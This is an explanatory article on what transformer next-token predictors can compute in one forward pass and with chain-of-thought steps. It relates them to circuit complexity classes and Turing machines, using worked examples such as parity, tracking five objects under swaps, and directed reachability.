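# What Next-Token Predictors Can Compute and Learn: The Theorems and Their Limits

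## What does it mean for a next-token predictor to compute something?

A next-token predictor is a function that takes a sequence of text and returns what comes next. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are next-token predictors. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict each word from the words before it. The trained model writes an answer by predicting one word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Whether such a system can carry out any computation or only some is a mathematical question, and theorists have answered much of it since 2019. They have proved that intermediate steps add a great deal of power, and that with enough steps even very simple predictors, such as linear ones, suffice. Their theorems use "compute" in a precise sense, which needs some definitions.

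### From one token to many

Tokens are the units of text that a model handles. In practice a token is a word or a fragment of one, but in the theory it can be any symbol from a finite set, often just 0 or 1. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) defines a next-token predictor as a function f that assigns a single token f(x) to every finite string of tokens x. The apply-and-append step adds f(x) to the end of x. Autoregressive generation repeats this step T times, each time on the longer string, and so adds T new tokens. If the original string is the question, the last new token is the answer and the new tokens before it are the chain of thought.

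The same f acts at every step, just as a deployed chatbot uses the same parameters for its first token and its thousandth. For yes/no problems, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) takes a final token of 1 to mean yes and lets the number of steps depend on the input length n. Real models output a probability for each possible token, and the randomness in a chatbot's replies comes from sampling among them, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains. Always taking the most probable token gives a deterministic function f again.

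For example, the parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. (Some versions of the problem count only the ones in a chosen subset of positions.) The string 1101 contains three ones, so its parity is 1. An equals sign marks the end of the input. A predictor that computes parity without a chain of thought must satisfy f(1101=) = 1 and give the correct bit for every other string. Here T is 1, so f is evaluated only once.

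Another predictor outputs a running parity, one token for each input bit. It compares the next input bit with the parity so far (0 at the start) and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| Step | Input bit | Parity so far | Token produced | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1101=1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1101=10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1101=100 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1101=1001 |

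The fourth token, 1, is the answer. The first token is also 1, but only by coincidence. For the input 1100, the same rule produces 1, 0, 0, 0, so the first token is 1 but the answer is 0. Each step only has to find two bits and compare them, however long the input is.

The definition allows f to be any function from strings to tokens, even one that no computer can calculate, so it is trivially true that some next-token predictor computes parity. The claim becomes interesting only when it is about a restricted class of predictors, such as neural networks of a given design, and covers inputs of every length. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) points out that for any single length, a large enough model can store a lookup table. For parity, this table has 16 entries when the input is 4 bits long, and more entries than there are atoms in the observable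 universe when it is 300 bits long.

### Expressing, learning and training

A class of predictors expresses a function if some setting of its parameters computes that function. A theorist can prove this by choosing the parameters by hand, without using data or training. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* compares this to treating the network as a programmable computer.

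In the definition of learning that Joshi and colleagues use, an unknown member of the class labels a set of random inputs. An algorithm learns the class if it finds a good predictor from a finite number of these examples, whichever member labelled them and whatever the distribution of inputs. "Good" means that with probability at least 1 − δ the predictor errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. The number of examples needed is the sample complexity. For classes with yes/no outputs, it depends mainly on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives the standard result that the sample complexity is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

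Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits and the label is the parity of the bits at a hidden subset of positions. There are about a million possible subsets. Joshi and colleagues show that (2/ε)(log N + log(1/δ)) examples are enough to learn a finite class of N candidates. Here that comes to a few thousand examples for 1% error (ε = 0.01) with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01). Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can quickly find a subset that fits them all.

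Ordinary training is one particular algorithm, which makes many small changes to a network's parameters, each meant to reduce the error on some of the examples. It can fail to find parameters that would solve a task even when they exist. Parity is one example. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a result that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can express parity with a fixed number of layers if their internal vectors may grow with the input. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on the parity of the whole input, with between 256 and 65,536 examples, and the networks failed to fit even those examples. The researchers attribute this to the optimization, because a lack of data would have caused errors only on new inputs.

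A proof that a class of networks can express a function leaves open whether anyone will ever train one to compute it. A proof that the class cannot express the function is stronger in practice, because it means no training method can produce a network that computes it. But it rules out only perfect performance on all inputs. Daniel Hsu, a researcher at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that there are special cases of the problem that a model "could handle just fine."

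### Correct prefixes and a model's own output

In training, the network predicts each word of an existing text from the actual words before it, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. This method is called teacher forcing. For example, the training text 1101=1001 supplies four exercises on the running parity: 1101= should give 1, 1101=1 should give 0, 1101=10 should give 0, and 1101=100 should give 1.

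During generation, the predictor reads its own earlier output instead of the correct text. Suppose it outputs 1 instead of 0 at step 2 and then applies the rule perfectly. It produces 1, 1, 1, 0, and the final answer is wrong. Teacher forcing would have scored the same predictor at three out of four. The difference is greater on long chains. If each step fails independently with probability p, the final parity after T steps is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2p)^T)/2, because a second mistake cancels the first. With p at 1% and 100 steps, that is about 57%, little better than guessing.

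The trouble arises only when the predictor makes errors, because a predictor that is right on every prefix of a correct chain will reproduce the whole chain on its own, one token at a time. Joshi and colleagues use this in their method for learning from complete chains, which returns any predictor in the class that matches every token of every example.

### Transformers, Turing machines and circuits

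Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it works in detail. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, and each layer has two parts.

The attention part moves information between positions. For position i, it computes a score s_j for each position j up to and including i, which is the dot product of a "query" vector from i and a "key" vector from j. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight on j is exp(s_j) divided by the sum of exp(s_k) over all positions k up to and including i. Position i then receives the weighted average of the "value" vectors from these positions. The feed-forward part transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final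 position determines the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token.

If attention gives equal weight to each bit of 1101, it outputs 3/4, the fraction of ones, which is enough to tell whether ones are in the majority. Parity requires more numerical precision because it changes whenever the count of ones changes by one, and in a string of 1,000 bits the fractions for 500 and 501 ones differ by only a thousandth. A common assumption is log precision, meaning that each number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. Some theorems also replace softmax with hard attention, which returns the value at the highest-scoring position, or the average of the values if several positions tie. A layer can process all positions at the same time, so a transformer of fixed depth has the same number of consecutive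 stages per forward pass for ten tokens as for ten thousand.

A Turing machine works strictly in sequence. Alan Turing described it in 1936 as a device with a finite table of rules, a current state from a finite list, and a head over an unlimited tape of cells. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head. Based on that symbol and the current state, the rules determine which symbol it writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right or stays put, and which state comes next. Computing parity takes just two states, "even" and "odd". The machine starts in "even", moves along the input and switches state at every 1. On 1101 it passes through odd, even, even, odd, which is the running parity. With enough steps and tape, a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a computer can. Theorists measure time by the number of steps it takes and memory by the number of cells it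 uses.

The usual model of parallel computation is a Boolean circuit, made of gates such as AND, OR and NOT, wired from the input bits to an output without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. To find the parity of 1101, a circuit can compare the bits in pairs (1 and 1 give 0, 0 and 1 give 1) and then compare the two results, 0 and 1, to get 1. That takes two rounds for 4 bits, three for 8, and about log n for n bits. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length, and theorists usually insist that some simple procedure can generate them all. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider circuits the natural model to compare transformers with, because a fixed number of layers corresponds closely to a constant depth.

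### The order of the complexity classes

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources needed to solve them. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | What solves its problems | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
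| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates added, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 | Deciding whether most bits in a string are 1 |
| NC1 | Circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates have two inputs | Finding the final order of five objects after a long series of shuffles |
| L | A Turing machine with a logarithmic amount of working memory, enough to keep track of a few positions in the input | Deciding whether a route joins two points on a map of two-way streets |
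| NL | The same machine with the power to guess, where the answer is yes if some series of guesses leads to yes | The same question for one-way streets |
| P | A Turing machine that takes a polynomial number of steps | Finding the output of a given circuit on a given input |

Parity lies in TC0 but outside AC0. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the 1980s that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity or majority. So AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. Nobody has such a proof for the other neighbours in the table. Most theorists believe that every step up adds problems, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that whether TC0 equals P remains open. This affects how firmly one can state the limits of transformers. If a type of transformer can solve only problems in AC0, then it cannot compute parity. If it can solve only problems in TC0,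 then it cannot solve the shuffling problem, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ, which Altabaa and colleagues still listed as a conjecture in October 2026.

The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 has not settled these questions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from an unreleased OpenAI model. One of them, L = BPL, means that random choices add no power to machines with logarithmic memory, but none of the titles mentions a separation between classes in the table. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the statement that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in the field so far, but added that it gives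 no technique for separating the traditional classes. Separating them is hard partly because a proof must rule out so many algorithms. Fortnow wrote in another post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that proving P ≠ NP would require showing that every possible set of neural network weights, and every other efficient algorithm, fails on a problem such as finding a large group of mutual friends.

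## What can a transformer work out before it writes anything?

A transformer that must answer at once has a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a TC0 circuit can compute anything that a transformer of fixed depth and log precision computes in one pass. They built the circuit one layer at a time. If the classes in the table above differ, then there are many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly but such a transformer cannot solve in one pass.

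### From layers to circuits

With log precision, the vector at each position has c log n bits for some constant c, so it can take only n^c different values. A circuit can therefore compute any function of the vector with a lookup table that has one row for each value. Each row is an AND gate that outputs 1 only when the vector has that value. For each bit of the result, an OR gate combines the rows in which that bit should be 1. The circuit has depth three, counting the NOT gates. The table is large, but its size is polynomial in n. A table for 10-bit vectors has 1,024 rows, and a table for pairs of them has about a million.

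The circuit first uses a lookup table to turn each token and its position into a vector. It then simulates each layer in five stages, working on all positions in parallel.

| Part of the layer | How the circuit does it | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Unnormalized attention weight for each pair of positions | Lookup table | 3 |
| Total of these weights for each position | Addition of up to n numbers | a |
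| Each value vector times its share of the total | Lookup table | 3 |
| Sum of the weighted vectors | Addition of up to n numbers | a |
| Feed-forward part | Lookup table | 3 |

Here a is the depth of a circuit for addition. One layer takes depth 9 + 2a, and a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d. The formula does not contain the input length n, so the circuit does not get deeper as the input gets longer. The exponential in softmax needs no separate circuit because the first table already includes it.

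Only the additions need majority gates. A lookup table can handle an operation on a few short numbers, but a sum combines n of them. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with constant depth and polynomial size can't add up n bits. If it could, it could also compare the total with n/2 and so compute majority, which Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved impossible for such circuits. The same argument applies to an average, which is a sum divided by n.

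With majority gates, a constant-depth circuit can count the ones in a string. Adding constant 0s or 1s to the inputs of a majority gate turns it into a threshold gate, which checks whether at least k of the original inputs are 1. To count the ones in a string of n bits, the circuit uses n threshold gates side by side, one for each k from 1 to n. On 1101, the gates for k = 1, 2 and 3 output 1 and the gate for k = 4 outputs 0, so the count is three. Adding numbers with several bits is harder, but theorists have long known a constant-depth circuit of threshold gates that adds n integers of n bits each. Merrill and Sabharwal convert the transformer's floating-point numbers to long integers, add them exactly with this circuit, and round the result.

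They also show that a Turing machine with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for each input length. Some such condition is needed for a meaningful comparison with ordinary complexity classes, because a family of unrelated circuits can "solve" even undecidable problems if someone wires in the right answer for each length. With this condition, the bound places a forward pass inside L, so a forward pass can solve nothing harder than deciding whether a route joins two points on a map of two-way streets. Unless TC0 equals P, a forward pass cannot decide in general whether a given grammar generates a given sentence, or whether a set of if-then rules is consistent.

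The main assumption is log precision. If anything, this allows more precision than real networks have, since they store each number in a fixed 16 or 32 bits, however long the text. The assumption rules out a vector that holds the entire input, which would let one feed-forward step do the whole computation.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d if the input includes a description of the circuit. It uses two layers for each level of the circuit. The first copies each gate's value to its outgoing wires, and the second averages each gate's incoming wires and compares the average with the gate's threshold. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a result that log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0 without such a description if their vectors may grow polynomially with the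 input.

Developers can train transformers on huge amounts of text because transformers process all positions at the same time. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

### Hard attention and fixed precision

Two changes to the transformer remove its ability to average, and each lowers the bound from TC0 to AC0. One is the strictest form of hard attention, where every position copies the value from a single highest-scoring position. A circuit can do this without addition. To check that position j has the highest score, it compares j with every other position by lookup table and combines the results with an AND gate. OR gates then copy that position's value. The lookup tables stay small enough because each vector depends on only two vectors from the layer before, so the number of possible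 values remains polynomial even if the numbers have unlimited precision.

The other change is to store each number in a fixed number of bits, whichever form of attention the network uses. Uniform attention over 1,000 tokens gives each a weight of 1/1,000. If the smallest positive number that the network can store is 1/256, this weight rounds to zero and the network loses the information. With more bits, the same problem occurs on longer texts.

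A transformer with strict hard attention, or with a fixed number of bits per number, cannot compute majority or parity on inputs of every length. These two limits don't depend on any conjecture, because AC0 is provably smaller than TC0.

### What Hahn proved about parity

People often drop the conditions from the last point and say that transformers cannot compute parity. The claim goes back to a 2020 paper by Michael Hahn, which began the study of what attention cannot do. Chen, Peng and Wu point out in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) that Hahn's impossibility proof covers hard attention but does not extend to softmax attention, and that two layers with softmax attention are enough to compute parity.

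Hahn proved a weaker result for softmax attention. It applies to networks whose internal functions are smooth, meaning that there is a fixed limit on how fast their outputs can change as their inputs change. Flipping one bit out of n then changes the final output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the probabilities for "odd" and "even" draw closer together as the string grows. The network can still give the right answer the higher probability, but only by a small margin on long strings.

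Parity lies in TC0. With a little more wiring, the circuit that counts ones can output 1 if the count is exactly 1, 3, 5 or any other odd number. A transformer can compute parity in a similar way. Its first layer averages the bits to get the number of ones, k. Its second layer attends to position k, whose position vector can include a mark for odd or even. On 1101, the first layer finds three ones, and the second attends to position 3, which is marked "odd".

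### Tracking five objects

The standard example of a problem that is probably too hard for one forward pass is finding the final order of five objects in a row, given a list of swaps.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

With two objects, this would be parity. An odd number of swaps reverses them and an even number leaves them as they were, so counting the swaps is enough. With five objects, the order of the swaps matters, so no simple count gives the answer.

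Combining the swaps in pairs is faster than going through the list one at a time. The first two swaps together move the object in position 1 to position 3, the one in 2 to 1, and the one in 3 to 2. The last two exchange positions 1 and 5, and positions 3 and 4. Combining these two rearrangements gives E C D A B. A list of n swaps takes about log₂ n rounds, so 1,000 swaps take ten. Each round is easy, since there are only 120 ways to rearrange five objects. But longer lists need more rounds, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

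This does not prove that a transformer must fail, because a cleverer method using majority gates might exist. Such a method is doubtful, though, because David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is NC1-complete, which means that a TC0 circuit for it would yield TC0 circuits for every problem in NC1.

Barrington's proof turns a circuit into a list of shuffles of five objects, where 0 means "leave the objects alone" and 1 means a certain cyclic shuffle of all five. To compute x AND y, the list carries out the shuffle for x and the shuffle for y, then undoes the one for x, then undoes the one for y. If x or y is 0, the other shuffle cancels and the objects end up where they started. If both are 1, the shuffles don't cancel, because their order matters, and for a suitable pair the result is again a cyclic shuffle of all five, which stands for 1. Each level of AND gates makes the list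 about four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth gives a list of polynomial length. Each cyclic shuffle can be done with four swaps, so a list of swaps is enough.

This works only with five or more objects. With four or fewer, applying the do-and-undo pattern to its own results a few times leaves every object where it started, and TC0 circuits can track the objects.

### Finding a route through one-way streets

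Another standard example is directed reachability, the problem of deciding whether one-way streets lead from one point to another. It is NL-complete.

This problem can also be solved in logarithmically many rounds. The first round finds all pairs of points at most two streets apart, the second all pairs at most four apart, the third eight, and so on. To double the distance, a circuit checks for every pair whether the first point can reach some third point from which the second can be reached. With n points, that is n³ combinations per round, all of which the circuit can check in parallel.

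If a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer could solve directed reachability on inputs of every length, TC0 would equal NL. NC1 lies between those two classes, so TC0 would also equal NC1. The limit on reachability is therefore safer than the limit that assumes TC0 differs from NC1, because it follows from that assumption and could hold even if the assumption is false.

### Has anyone proved the classes different?

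Nobody appears to have separated TC0 from NC1 or NL in 2026. Researchers post new results in the field to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC, 2026). Of the 147 most recent reports there as of 21 November, none has a title that announces such a result. The closest in subject is William Hoza's proof that NL = UL, which means that a guessing machine with logarithmic memory never needs more than one series of guesses that leads to yes. The proof has no bearing on whether TC0 is smaller than NC1 or NL.

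No title in OpenAI's collection reports such a separation either. Complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *Podcast about the Topic* that the collection also lacks a proof that some problem in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, requires circuits of more than polynomial size.

Current methods are far from separating TC0 from NC1. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) made the first progress in a decade on circuits with two layers of threshold gates. It gives a function that requires about n^2.5 gates. The function comes from a class that allows exponential time and instant answers to any question in NP, yet the result does not rule out a two-layer circuit with n³ gates. A separation would require ruling out circuits of every polynomial size and every constant depth, for a problem as easy as tracking five objects.

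Until someone does, the limits on swaps and reachability remain conditional.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu avoided the problem by using a limitation of decoders that circuits do not share. In a decoder, the kind of transformer behind today's chatbots, each position can read only itself and earlier positions. They chose a task that requires a chain of lookups, with the biggest tables first in the input and the question last.

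Suppose a prompt lists who headed each company in each year, then which company each person works for, and ends with a name and a year, such as "Ana, 2019". Three layers are enough for a transformer to find who headed Ana's company in 2019. In the first layer, the position of "Ana" retrieves her company from the second list. In the second, the position of "2019" copies the company from the position of "Ana". In the third, the position of "2019" uses the company and the year to find the answer in the first list.

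A narrow network with two layers fails at this task. The position of "Ana" cannot look up the answer because it comes before the year and has no access to it. The same is true of the line in the second table that gives Ana's company, which comes even earlier. A wide network with two layers can succeed. In the first layer, Ana's line could collect the heads of her company for all years, while the position of "2019" picks up her name. In the second layer, the position of "2019" finds Ana's line and selects the head for that year. This requires the line's vector to have room for the whole list of heads.

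The general task, L-sequential function composition, has L such lookups, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Let H be the number of attention heads in a layer, d the number of values in each head's vectors and p the number of bits per value. The theorem states that a decoder with L layers cannot solve the task on prompts of length n if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

For any fixed L, the width of an L-layer transformer must grow as some power of n, but with L + 1 layers, a width that grows as a power of log n is enough. A one-layer transformer can also solve the task without that much width if it writes down the L intermediate results.

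The proof treats the network as a conversation among players who each hold one of the tables. In each layer, a player receives messages from the players before it, and the network's width limits the length of these messages. After each layer, Chen, Peng and Wu find a large set of possible early tables that all produce the same messages to the later players. After L layers, this set still contains two tables that require different answers. The last player has received the same messages in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in at least one of them.

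The argument holds even if the feed-forward parts can compute any function. The limit comes from how much information can move between positions, which is also why the theorem covers only decoders. In an encoder, where every position can read every other, about log L layers suffice for the same task. Chen, Peng and Wu show that proving a comparable limit for encoders would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had already given an unconditional bound for composing two functions, but only for a single layer.

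The new theorem is very weak for networks of realistic size. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. On a prompt of a million tokens, this excludes two-layer networks only if Hdp is at most 1.06, and every real network exceeds that. The result matters because it proves, without any unproven assumption, that a deeper network can do something a shallower one can match only with a large increase in width, but it does not predict where any particular model will fail.

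### More depth, blank tokens and loops

Three changes can make a transformer more powerful without having it write out any steps. The number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length. The network can run the same block of layers several times (looping), which adds depth without adding parameters. Or the user can append blank filler tokens to the question (padding).

Padding the input with filler tokens adds positions, which gives a transformer room for more parallel work. Without padding, one attention layer makes about n² comparisons between positions on an input of length n, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or more. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows what a transformer of fixed depth can compute when the number of filler tokens may be any polynomial in the input length. It can compute exactly AC0 with a constant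 number of bits per number, and exactly TC0 with log precision.

These results depend unusually little on the details of the transformer. They hold for both softmax attention and averaging hard attention. Precision beyond logarithmic adds no computing power, and neither does extra width at log precision. The results require only that each vector have at least about log n bits in total, enough to tell the positions apart. (The networks for different input lengths may differ, as long as a machine with logarithmic memory can construct them all.) Padding does not take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no number of blank tokens will let such a transformer track five objects through lists of every length.

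Extra depth lets a transformer compute the combined effect of a list of n swaps. Each position starts with one swap. In the first round, every position combines its swap with the one just before it, so it holds the effect of two swaps. In the second, it combines this result with the one from two positions back, which covers four swaps. In the third, it uses the result from four positions back, and so on. After about log n rounds, the last position holds the effect of the entire list. The same block of layers can do every round, so a looped transformer can compute this without extra parameters or padding.

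A transformer can solve directed reachability by combining padding and looping. The filler tokens handle the n³ combinations, and each pass through the loop doubles the distance covered. More generally, Svete and colleagues show that a padded transformer that repeats its block about (log n)^k times, where k is a whole number of at least 1, can solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of depth (log n)^k and polynomial size can solve. If the transformer uses a constant number of bits per number and vectors whose width grows with log n, it can solve exactly the problems that circuits of the same depth and size can solve without threshold gates. Both classes of problems contain all of NL even when k = 1.

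The TC0 bound excludes only a single network that works for lists of every length. A fixed network can still handle long lists, because the number of doubling rounds grows logarithmically with length. A million swaps take 20 rounds, so even if each round required two layers, an ordinary transformer with 40 layers could express the solution for every list up to that length. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the bound leaves room for success on short inputs.

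Some problems would remain out of reach even with far more looping. For any fixed k, a padded transformer with (log n)^k repetitions can solve only problems in NC, the class that parallel computers can solve in a number of rounds that grows as a power of log n. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, such a transformer cannot, for example, find the output of an arbitrary circuit on a given input, because the gates may form a chain about as long as the input. Working through that chain takes a number of consecutive stages that grows like n rather than log n, and a transformer gets those stages when it writes out its intermediate steps.

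## How much power does writing out intermediate steps add?

When a transformer writes a token and reads it back, the result of one forward pass becomes part of the input to the next. A network with 40 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore work through up to 40,000 layers in a row. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the tokens as the only thing that persists from one pass to the next. (Real systems also store internal vectors to save time, but they could recompute these from the tokens.)

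### Unlimited steps

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that transformers are Turing complete, meaning that for every Turing machine, some transformer accepts exactly the same strings. Their transformer carries out one step of the machine for each output and may produce as many outputs as it needs. It uses only one encoder layer to read the input and three decoder layers to produce the output. For a machine with q states and s symbols, each vector has 2q + 4s + 11 entries, which is 41 for five states and five symbols.

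The proof requires numbers of unlimited precision, because the network must label more and more positions. Without position labels, the network gives the same output for any two strings with the same proportions of each symbol. The strings 10 and 1100 are both half ones, but their parities are 1 and 0, so such a network cannot compute parity however many steps it takes. Pérez and colleagues show that a fixed number of bits causes the same kind of failure, since it allows only finitely many labels.

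Many later proofs reuse their technique, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The original construction uses hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax attention, which real models use.

### What a given number of steps buys

Turing completeness gives no limit on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, related that number to ordinary computing time and memory. Let CoT(t) be the class of problems that some transformer of fixed depth and log precision can solve by writing t tokens, where t may depend on the input length n. Let TIME(t) and SPACE(t) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about t steps and about t memory cells. With ⊆ meaning "is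 contained in", the result is:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

So t tokens are enough to do anything that a Turing machine does in t steps. The proof is a simulation, described below.

The two upper limits come from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. To save memory, the machine keeps only the tokens written so far and recomputes everything else for each new token. One forward pass needs only logarithmic memory, which the machine can erase and reuse. To save time, the machine instead stores the key and value vectors of every position and rereads them for each new token. With 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 written ones, each attention head handles about two million pairs of positions.

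| Tokens written | What the transformer can solve | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Probably nothing beyond TC0 | L |
| About n | Everything that takes linear time, such as tracking five objects | Quadratic time and linear memory |
| About n² | Everything that takes quadratic time, such as directed reachability | Time n⁴ and memory n² |
| Any polynomial in n | Everything in P | P |

**Logarithmic.** Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem for which log n tokens would help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed why. Ten binary tokens, for example, can form only 1,024 chains, and a circuit can test them all at once. For each chain, it checks whether every token is the one the transformer would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and its last token is the answer.

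For an input of length n, there are n possible chains of log₂ n binary tokens, so the circuit stays polynomial in size and constant in depth. If one forward pass is in TC0, so is the whole run. With a constant number of bits per number, the same argument shows that the run is in AC0, so the transformer still cannot compute the parity of long strings. The method fails for chains of n tokens because there are 2ⁿ of them.

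If the number of intermediate tokens can grow linearly with the input, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states. For example, it can track five objects by writing their order after each swap. There are only 120 orders, so each can be a single token, and the next one depends only on the current order and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses n + 1 intermediate tokens for an input of length n. If TC0 and NC1 differ, transformers can't simulate every finite automaton in a single forward pass.

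The upper limits also restrict what a model can do with n tokens. For example, if n tokens were enough to check whether a string fits a context-free grammar (the kind that describes nested phrases), whichever grammar is chosen, then a Turing machine could do the same check in roughly quadratic time, which is faster than the best algorithms that Merrill and Sabharwal cite.

With about n² intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve directed reachability by depth-first search, which follows one-way links between points, marks each point it visits and backs up at dead ends. This search takes linear time on a computer that can jump to any memory cell. But the transformer simulates a Turing machine, which has to move its head one cell at a time and may take quadratic time. Merrill and Sabharwal think fewer tokens may be enough.

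**Polynomial.** Transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P. For most values of t, there is a gap between what the simulation achieves and what the upper limit allows, but it disappears for polynomials because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial. This was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. P includes evaluating arbitrary circuits and checking if-then rules for consistency, which a single pass probably cannot do. But n³ steps also count as polynomial, and for an input of 1,000 tokens that is a billion forward passes.

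### A Turing machine written out as text

The simulation writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction the head moved. The text contains only a list of changes to the tape, never a full copy of it.

Take a machine that checks whether a row of a's followed by b's has equally many of each. It replaces the first a with x, moves right to the first b and replaces that with y. Then it moves left until it reaches an x, takes one step right and starts again. If it finds no more a's or b's, it accepts. On the input ab, it starts at cell 1 in the state "find a". (Merrill and Sabharwal give the machine a separate input tape, but one tape keeps the example short.)

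| Step | State before | Head at cell | Symbol there | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find a | 1 | a, from the input | find b, x, right |
| 2 | find b | 2 | b, from the input | return, y, left |
| 3 | return | 1 | x, from step 1 | find a, x, right |

To produce the third token, the transformer takes the state "return" from the second token. Attention adds up the moves so far, one right and one left, which shows that the head is back at cell 1. A second attention operation finds the most recent earlier step with the head at cell 1, which is step 1, when the machine wrote an x. The feed-forward part then applies the machine's rule for "return" and x.

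Reading the original input at step 3 would be a mistake, because cell 1 originally contained an a, which in the state "return" would send the head further left, off the end of the input. The input gives the right symbol only for cells the machine has not yet written to. Unwritten cells beyond the input are blank. At step 4 the machine reads the y in cell 2 and moves right, and at step 5 it reads a blank in cell 3 and accepts.

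The machine has five states (the three above, "accept" and "reject"), five symbols (a, b, x, y and blank) and three moves (left, right and stay), so 75 different tokens are enough for inputs of any length. A longer computation needs more tokens and slightly more precise numbers, but no extra layers or parameters.

### Making the lookup exact

Attention averages values instead of adding them, so if the moves add up to h, the network gets h/i at position i. Cell 1, for example, appears as 1/3 at position 3 and as 1/5 at position 5, so comparing the two numbers directly would not show that they refer to the same cell.

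The network can also compute 1/i by averaging a value that is 1 at a marker at the start of the text and 0 everywhere else. Cell 1 then gives the pair (1/3, 1/3) at position 3 and (1/5, 1/5) at position 5. Both pairs point in the same direction and differ only in length. Layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and then removes differences in length by scaling the vector to a fixed length.

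Merrill and Sabharwal apply it to the four numbers h/i, 1/i, −h/i and −1/i. Their mean is already zero, and the scaling cancels i:

φ(h) = (h, 1, −h, −1) / √(2h² + 2).

They call this the layer-norm hash. The attention score for cells q and k is the dot product of their hashes:

φ(q) · φ(k) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

Two visits to cell 1 give a score of 2/√4 = 1, while cells 1 and 2 give 3/√10, or about 0.95. In general, (q² + 1)(k² + 1) exceeds (qk + 1)² by exactly (q − k)², so the score is 1 only if the cells are the same. An exact match therefore always has the highest score.

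Comparing cell 100 with cell 101 gives a score only about five billionths below the 1 that an exact match gets. Softmax would give both cells almost the same weight, so the proof uses averaging hard attention, which ignores everything below the highest score. Log precision is enough to tell the scores apart because the gap for cell h shrinks only like 1/h⁴, so representing it takes about four times as many bits as writing down h.

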